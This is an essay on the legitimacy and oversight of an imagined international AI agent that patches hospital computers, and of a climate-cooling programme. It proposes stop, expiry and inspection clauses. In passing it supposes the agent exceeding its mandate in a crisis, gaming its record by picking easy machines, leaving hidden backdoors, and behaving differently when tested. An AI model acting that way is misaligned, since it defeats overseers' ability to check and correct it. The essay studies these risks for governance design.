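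Álvarez, in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, describes this model as combining consent twice, first from individuals into states and then from states into organizations. He objects that it underestimates how far international legitimacy should constrain national democracies. This objection applies to the cooling programme because even a perfectly democratic government can ignore the people in other countries who live under the particles it releases.

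Besson (2016) argues in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* that international law can have authority for reasons other than consent, but that a democratic state's refusal exempts that state. Democratic peoples disagree in good faith, and the exemption gives each of them an equal voice. Consent must also be free, fair and informed, so a government that can't test the repair agent may not be able to consent properly.

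Besson's view works well for the repair agent, which would skip computers in Norway if Norway refused. With the cooling programme, one people's exception would override every other people's choice, which fits badly with the equality the exception is supposed to protect.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit is concerned with domination, living under a power that others can use as they please. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he argues that a state is legitimate only if its people share equally in controlling it, and that an important part of this control is being able to challenge decisions effectively. Under his "tough-luck test", people who lose out should be able to reasonably put a decision down to bad luck rather than to somebody's unchecked power over them. Pettit applies a similar idea to international bodies, which he thinks should answer to states that represent their people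 and not be controlled by a few powerful states.

The farmer could pass Pettit's test after a dry year if he had a fair chance beforehand to challenge the dose, through his own government and before a tribunal able to lower it. A complaints address alone would not be enough. This standard requires more than Buchanan and Keohane's informed critics, because the challenge has to be able to change what the AI does.

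### Could good results replace consent?

Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, thinks an international institution can have some legitimacy without democracy or a fair agreement. He builds on Raz's service conception to argue that people should defer to an institution if they would treat others more justly by following its rules than by relying on their own judgment. This standard may be easy to meet, because national politicians often know little about foreigners and have strong reasons to favour their own voters. Lefkowitz treats meeting Buchanan and Keohane's conditions as evidence that an institution's officials are making an honest effort.

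Christiano, whom Lefkowitz quotes, answers that such conditions may show that an institution produces acceptable results, but don't give people a reason to comply when they disagree with it. Lefkowitz replies that people's disagreements also reflect their own biases, so following the institution may still be the better way to treat others fairly.

This theory favours a capable AI more than the others do. Suppose governments that follow the repair agent's list leave 2% of their hospitals open to attack, while those that choose their own repairs leave 10% open. The second group would have a good reason to adopt the list, even if they disliked some entries. But that reason wouldn't automatically give the agent's operator a right to enter a computer whose owner objects. Showing that the cooling programme had better results could take decades.

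Lefkowitz also separates cases where states need common rules from cases where they can treat one another justly by keeping their distance. A country can refuse the repair agent and secure its own machines, so joining looks optional, at least if refusing doesn't endanger others. But Lefkowitz calls climate policy perhaps one of very few matters in which everyone has a large and roughly equal stake, so it is harder for a state to insist that cooling needs no common rules.

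The democratic theorist Robert Dahl doubted that any of this would make international bodies democratic. In a 1999 essay, *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?*, he pointed out that even in established democracies, citizens have little control over foreign policy, except on the rare issues that stir the whole country. They have even less control over international organizations. Dahl wanted countries to treat this loss of democratic control as a drawback of such organizations, not as a reason to do without them. Approving a short list of repairs would take very little control from voters, while handing over decisions about rainfall for decades would take a great deal.

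### What polls can tell governments

Surveys seem to offer a way to learn what people want without relying on their governments. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 70% of about 48,000 people in 47 countries thought AI needed regulation, and roughly three quarters expected international laws. The same year, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI well. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China.

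So although many people want international rules, they don't agree on who should enforce them. The questions were also about restraining AI, and wanting a law against dangerous models doesn't mean agreeing to let a foreign AI agent into the local clinic's computers.

Polls can still show governments when they may disagree with their people. A 2024 study led by Chad Baum surveyed more than 30,000 people in 30 countries about climate interventions. People in the Global South were generally more favourable than people in richer countries, even though African environment ministers had asked the year before for an agreement not to use solar geoengineering. The ministers may have misread their publics. But many respondents had probably never thought about the subject, while the ministers could draw on advisers and years of negotiations.

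Even a perfect poll wouldn't authorize anything. If three quarters of a hospital's patients told a pollster they approved of heart surgery, a surgeon would still need each patient's consent to operate. People answering a survey aren't making a decision they expect anyone to carry out, and they usually haven't seen a mandate with limits, risks and an end date. The pollster also chooses the question. High support would be useful evidence that people believe an institution has the right to act, but it wouldn't give the institution that right.

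A referendum comes much closer to popular consent, because voters know that their answer will count. Switzerland joined the UN in 2002 after 55% of voters and a bare majority of cantons approved. The cooling treaty could require each country to hold such a vote before joining, on the actual text of the mandate, including the maximum dose and the plan for winding down. The result would be evidence of consent in countries with free elections and a free press, but only about a quarter of the world's people live in democracies. Elsewhere, a government that controls the newspapers and counts the votes could easily report 95% in favour, however people had voted.

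## Can states keep control of a mandate that an AI carries out?

Even an honest referendum shows only what voters wanted on the day they voted. The repair agent might then run for ten years. By the end of that time, attackers would be using other flaws, the supplier would have replaced the model several times, and some of the governments that ratified the treaty would have lost power.

The agent would also have information that its supervisors lacked. After a few years, it would have worked inside more hospital networks than any ministry's engineers had. If the parties then asked whether they still needed the agent, most of the evidence would come from its own logs.

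### Mandates that nobody ends

International mandates often continue by habit even when people carry them out. More than 85% of the UN's active mandates contain no instructions on when to review or end them, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025). Peacekeeping missions are an exception. Member states tend to renew mandates by default even when a review is due. Since 2010, more than half of the General Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects have repeated over 80% of the previous resolution's text.

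In March 2026 the UN General Assembly agreed to put a review clause in every new or renewed mandate, and encouraged reviews every three to five years. The resolution passed by 168 votes to 4, according to Hossain's *UN80* (2026). But under the Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026), a mandate stays valid until the UN has fully carried it out, it expires on its own terms, or members decide to change or end it. A mandate could therefore stay in force even after a review finds that it has failed. Software could also change millions of machines in a month, so three years is a long time to wait for a review.

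Campaign groups have criticized automatic expiry. In a joint submission published by the human rights organization ISHR (2026), they asked the UN to protect human rights mandates from "arbitrary or standardised sunset provisions". Their request makes sense for a mandate to investigate abuses, because the government under investigation benefits if the mandate lapses. If the repair agent's mandate lapses, hospitals lose a service, but control of the computers goes back to their owners. Automatic expiry therefore suits the agent's mandate much better than an investigator's.

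### Six tests for a very capable official

Tony Rost, who directs an institute on the governance of superintelligence, considers a harder case in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. In this case, the system carrying out the mandate is far more capable than the people supervising it. Rost sets six tests and judges an arrangement inadequate if it fails any one of them. For each test, the table gives an existing institution and the result for an imagined superintelligent system.

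| Test | What it asks | Existing example | Result for the imagined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can the people affected assess the reasons for its decisions? | In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a secret sentencing formula, but not base a sentence on it alone | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can somebody see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
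| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators, who served for at most six months | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people challenge it effectively, so that it has no unchecked power over them? | The European Commission, which courts, governments and a parliament can restrain | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments can object to proposed EU laws | Fails, but better design may help |
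| Resilience | Can everything else keep working if it breaks? | Financial supervision after the 2008 crisis | Fails, but better design may help |

The imagined system is far more capable than any person or human institution at many government tasks. A constitution limits it to a stated field, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. National, regional and local governments keep all their other powers. Human institutions can restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and its authority must come up for renewal regularly. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so the failures don't come from it pursuing other goals.

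The legitimacy failure depends on why people can't follow a system's reasoning. They may lack the tools to inspect it, which engineers might fix, or the reasoning may be beyond any human mind even with full access. Rost expects the second problem from a system whose advantage lies in thinking in ways that people can't. Non-domination fails for a related reason. When officials have too much power, reformers can replace them or narrow their job, but if an AI's power comes from the gap in ability between it and people, a reform doesn't change that gap.

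Subsidiarity fails because the system's job keeps growing, and Rost describes three ways this can happen. First, legislatures may hand over more tasks because the system did the first ones well. A vote could extend the repair agent from hospitals to power stations. Second, the system may exceed its mandate in a crisis, and governments may approve afterwards because it worked. The repair agent could expand into a bank this way during an attack. Third, the boundary may be vague from the start. The agent could then expand into a cloud company whose servers hold hospital records. The first problem needs limits that are hard to amend, the second needs emergency rules written in advance, and the third needs an independent body to settle where the boundary lies.

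### Why the checks can fail together

A legislature can't set interest rates as well as a central bank can, but it can still hold the bank to account. The bank publishes minutes, its head answers questions in public, and politicians choose the next head. Even if the minutes are vague, the hearings and the appointment still work as checks, because legislators and their economists can see for themselves whether inflation is near the target.

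Rost argues that these checks would stop being independent if the overseers could no longer judge the system's work. They would still have its logs and explanations, but they couldn't understand the logs or test the explanations, so they would have little basis for deciding whether to impose a penalty.

Suppose each of three checks misses a bad decision 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss it 0.8% of the time. If all three rely on the same experts to understand the system, they may all miss it up to 20% of the time. A treaty that lists three forms of oversight could therefore provide little more protection than a treaty with one.

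Officials need to understand less to end a mandate than to use the other checks. They can let it expire without proving that anything went wrong, just as a company can let a supplier's contract lapse. Rost considers penalties the most workable part of accountability, as long as the system can't evade them.

### Did Rost assume the answer?

One objection is that the result follows from the definition, because a system defined as beyond human understanding will fail any test that requires people to understand it. Rost replies that the tests aren't rigged, since they give mixed results for existing institutions. That defends the tests, but it doesn't show that a more capable system must be incomprehensible. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. An agent may need extraordinary skill to discover a security hole, while an ordinary engineer can confirm in minutes that the patch closed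 it.

Evidence from current institutions is limited. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six existing arrangements by the same criteria, from sentencing software in American courts to AI companies' voluntary commitments. Legitimacy and non-domination were under strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. Publishing the sentencing software's formula would solve much of its problem, because it is a simple statistical model that its owner keeps secret. Publication does less for the most advanced models, which can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rost did all the ratings alone. The arrangements covering the strongest AI also tend to be the weakest as institutions, so the ratings can't show whether capable AI or poor design causes the strain.

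### Does a narrow job escape the problem?

Rost suggests limiting such a system to work whose results people can assess. The repair agent partly qualifies. A hospital can see whether its machines still run and whether the security hole is gone, but it may not notice if the agent copied a file or left itself a way back in. The cooling programme hardly qualifies, since its effect on a region's rainfall might take decades to measure.

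Police have already repaired computers across borders with a tool much simpler than AI. PlugX is malicious software that spreads on USB sticks, and hackers working for China used a version of it to steal information. French police and the security company Sekoia found that they could send infected computers a command to delete it. The FBI tested the command and confirmed that it didn't disturb a computer's normal functions or collect its contents, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The FBI then deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States between August 2024 and January 3, 2025, under nine successive warrants.

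The PlugX command did one thing, so the tests could cover nearly everything it might do. An AI agent is harder to test because it chooses its own steps on each machine. A treaty could make the agent's actions more like the PlugX command by letting it search for flaws freely in a laboratory but limiting it to fixed, tested repairs on other people's computers.

Using several competing systems would also help somewhat. A second agent, from a different supplier, could check each repair before it happens, and hospitals would have a replacement if the first one failed. Rost thinks any workable arrangement would need systems that check one another. But when two systems disagree, somebody has to decide which is right, and the supervisors may not be able to. The safest rule is to stop the repair whenever the systems disagree. That rule fails if both systems make the same mistake, which is more likely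 if their suppliers trained them on similar data.

### Can a good record replace understanding?

People often rely on experts whose reasoning they don't understand. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, defends his service conception, which judges an authority by whether people do better by following it. On this view, a hospital doesn't need to understand the agent's reasoning, but it needs grounds for thinking the agent does better than its own technicians. Placani, in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticizes the theory for requiring that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate.

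A record supports such a belief only up to a point. Suppose the agent has made 10,000 repairs without breaking a machine. If its true failure rate were 0.03%, the chance of such a run would be about 5% (0.9997^10,000), so a rate above that is unlikely. But at that rate, the next ten million repairs would break about 3,000 machines. The calculation also holds only if the next machines resemble the earlier ones and the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

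Rost adds that a powerful system changes the world it works in, so people can't easily tell what would have happened without it. Attacks might fall, for example, only because the police had arrested a gang. Rost also notes that the system may be able to shape the measures people use to judge it. The repair agent could earn an excellent record by choosing the easiest machines.

The parties could reduce both problems by choosing the order of repairs at random. If the agent can handle only half the hospitals in its first week, a lottery could decide which half, and inspectors could compare attacks and breakdowns in the two groups. The lottery would not lengthen the average wait. The cooling programme can't be tested this way because it affects the whole planet, leaving no untreated group for comparison.

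### A specimen mandate for the repair agent

With these limits in mind, a treaty could give the organization that runs the agent a mandate like this one.

1. Task. The organization may use the agent to close the security holes listed in Annex A on hospital computers, so that hospitals keep running during attacks. Adding a kind of repair takes three quarters of the parties, and applies only in states that accept it. Removing one takes a quarter. An emergency does not extend the list.
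2. Permitted means. The agent may use only repairs that independent engineers have tested on the same type of machine. It may not read or copy patients' files. It must leave a signature and, where possible, a way for the owner to undo the repair.
3. Excluded targets. The agent may not enter military or diplomatic systems, medical devices in use on a patient, or the attackers' own computers.
4. Consent of host states. The agent may enter computers in a state only while that state consents. The state may limit its consent to certain networks or withdraw it at any time. Owners may decline repairs.
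5. Reporting. A system that the agent cannot alter records every entry. The host state receives the record within a day, and the organization publishes it after ninety days. Inspectors examine 3,000 randomly chosen machines each month.
6. Stopping. A host state may stop the agent on its territory, and any three parties may stop it everywhere, without giving reasons. The agent must stop within an hour, and a general stop lasts until the parties vote to restart it.
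7. Expiry. The mandate ends after one year unless two thirds of the parties renew it in a recorded vote. It ends sooner if the supplier replaces the model, unless the parties approve the new one after fresh tests.
8. Compensation. The organization answers for everything the agent does. A fund pays owners for damage from a repair within thirty days, whether or not anyone was at fault.
9. Review. Before each renewal, experts with no ties to the supplier report on benefits, damage and whether national technicians could now do the work. A tribunal decides whether a disputed repair was within the mandate, and may forbid others like it.

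### What the clauses would fix

The task list, the excluded targets and the tribunal are meant to keep the job from growing. Designers could also build the agent to refuse orders that breach the mandate, as *Treaty-Following AI* proposes. Excluding attackers' computers matters because governments already want to go further than repair. Since October 1, 2026, Japan's police and armed forces have been able to enter and disable servers used for attacks before any damage occurs, the broadcaster TV Asahi reported. An agent that did this abroad would need a very different mandate. Without the exclusion, a mandate to protect hospitals could expand as far as the mandate to protect civilians did in Libya.

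Requiring host-state consent helps with non-domination by giving governments a way to contest the agent, but it would leave many machines unrepaired. Sekoia also sought consent in the PlugX operation, through a portal where each country could choose which networks to clean. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for data on their infections, 22 were interested in cleaning them, and ten went ahead. Security Affairs reported that researchers had seen the malware in more than 170 countries.

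States also have to consent early. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google described an AI framework that turned security patches into working attacks with no human involved. A software company that publishes a patch may therefore be showing attackers where to attack, which is one more reason for states to consent in advance to kinds of repair, while keeping the right to withdraw.

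Letting owners undo a repair also helps with non-domination, and there is a precedent for it. In 2026 the FBI changed settings on thousands of private routers, without the owners' prior knowledge, to shut out Russian military intelligence, according to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*. Owners could reverse the change with a factory reset, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Thwarts DNS Hijacking Network Controlled by Russian APT28 Hackers*. Undoing a repair may let the attackers back in, but a clinic needs that option if the repair stops its scanner from working.

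Reporting and inspection support accountability and make the agent's results easier for outsiders to judge. If the agent left a hidden way back into one machine in 500, 3,000 random inspections would have about a 0.2% chance (0.998^3,000) of missing every such machine. If it left one in only one machine in 10,000, that chance would be about 74%. Inspections also help only if the inspectors can recognize a hidden way in.

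The stop clause is meant to keep the agent corrigible, and it must be binding. When twelve national parliaments objected in 2012 to a proposed EU law on the right to strike, the European Commission only had to reconsider the proposal. It withdrew it, but said it did so because governments didn't support it. Under the specimen mandate, the agent must stop, and nobody has to be persuaded first. The organization should stop the agent by cutting off its network access and revoking its passwords, because a switch that relies on the agent's obedience won't work if the agent disobeys.

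Yearly expiry prevents a reverse veto, because a mandate that nobody renews ends. But deadlines alone can be weak. In 458 BC Rome made Cincinnatus dictator to handle a military crisis, and he resigned after sixteen days. As Rost points out, he lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. Modern emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies. The AI agent's passwords should expire with the mandate, so that someone has to act to keep the agent running.

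A lawful repair can ruin a clinic's records and leave the clinic with no claim. Compensation addresses this problem, which Rost's tests don't cover.

### What would still be missing

The mandate limits the agent to repairs that people can test, rather than making its reasoning easier to follow. This works only while people can still test the repairs. As flaws get subtler, engineers may need another AI to test whether a repair is safe, and the parties would then be trusting a second system that they can't fully check. Patients also have no direct say, since only governments and owners can refuse. The mandate doesn't provide for resilience either, because it doesn't require anyone to keep a second agent or a team of human technicians ready.

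That gap could make the expiry clause ineffective. After five years with the agent, hospitals may have let their own security staff go, and most governments would feel they had to vote to renew the mandate whatever the review found. A tenth clause could require each country to run its hospitals without the agent for one week a year, on dates that attackers don't know. The exercise would cost money, and some hospitals might suffer an attack that the agent would have prevented. But if governments thought even one week without the agent was too dangerous, they could hardly let the mandate expire.
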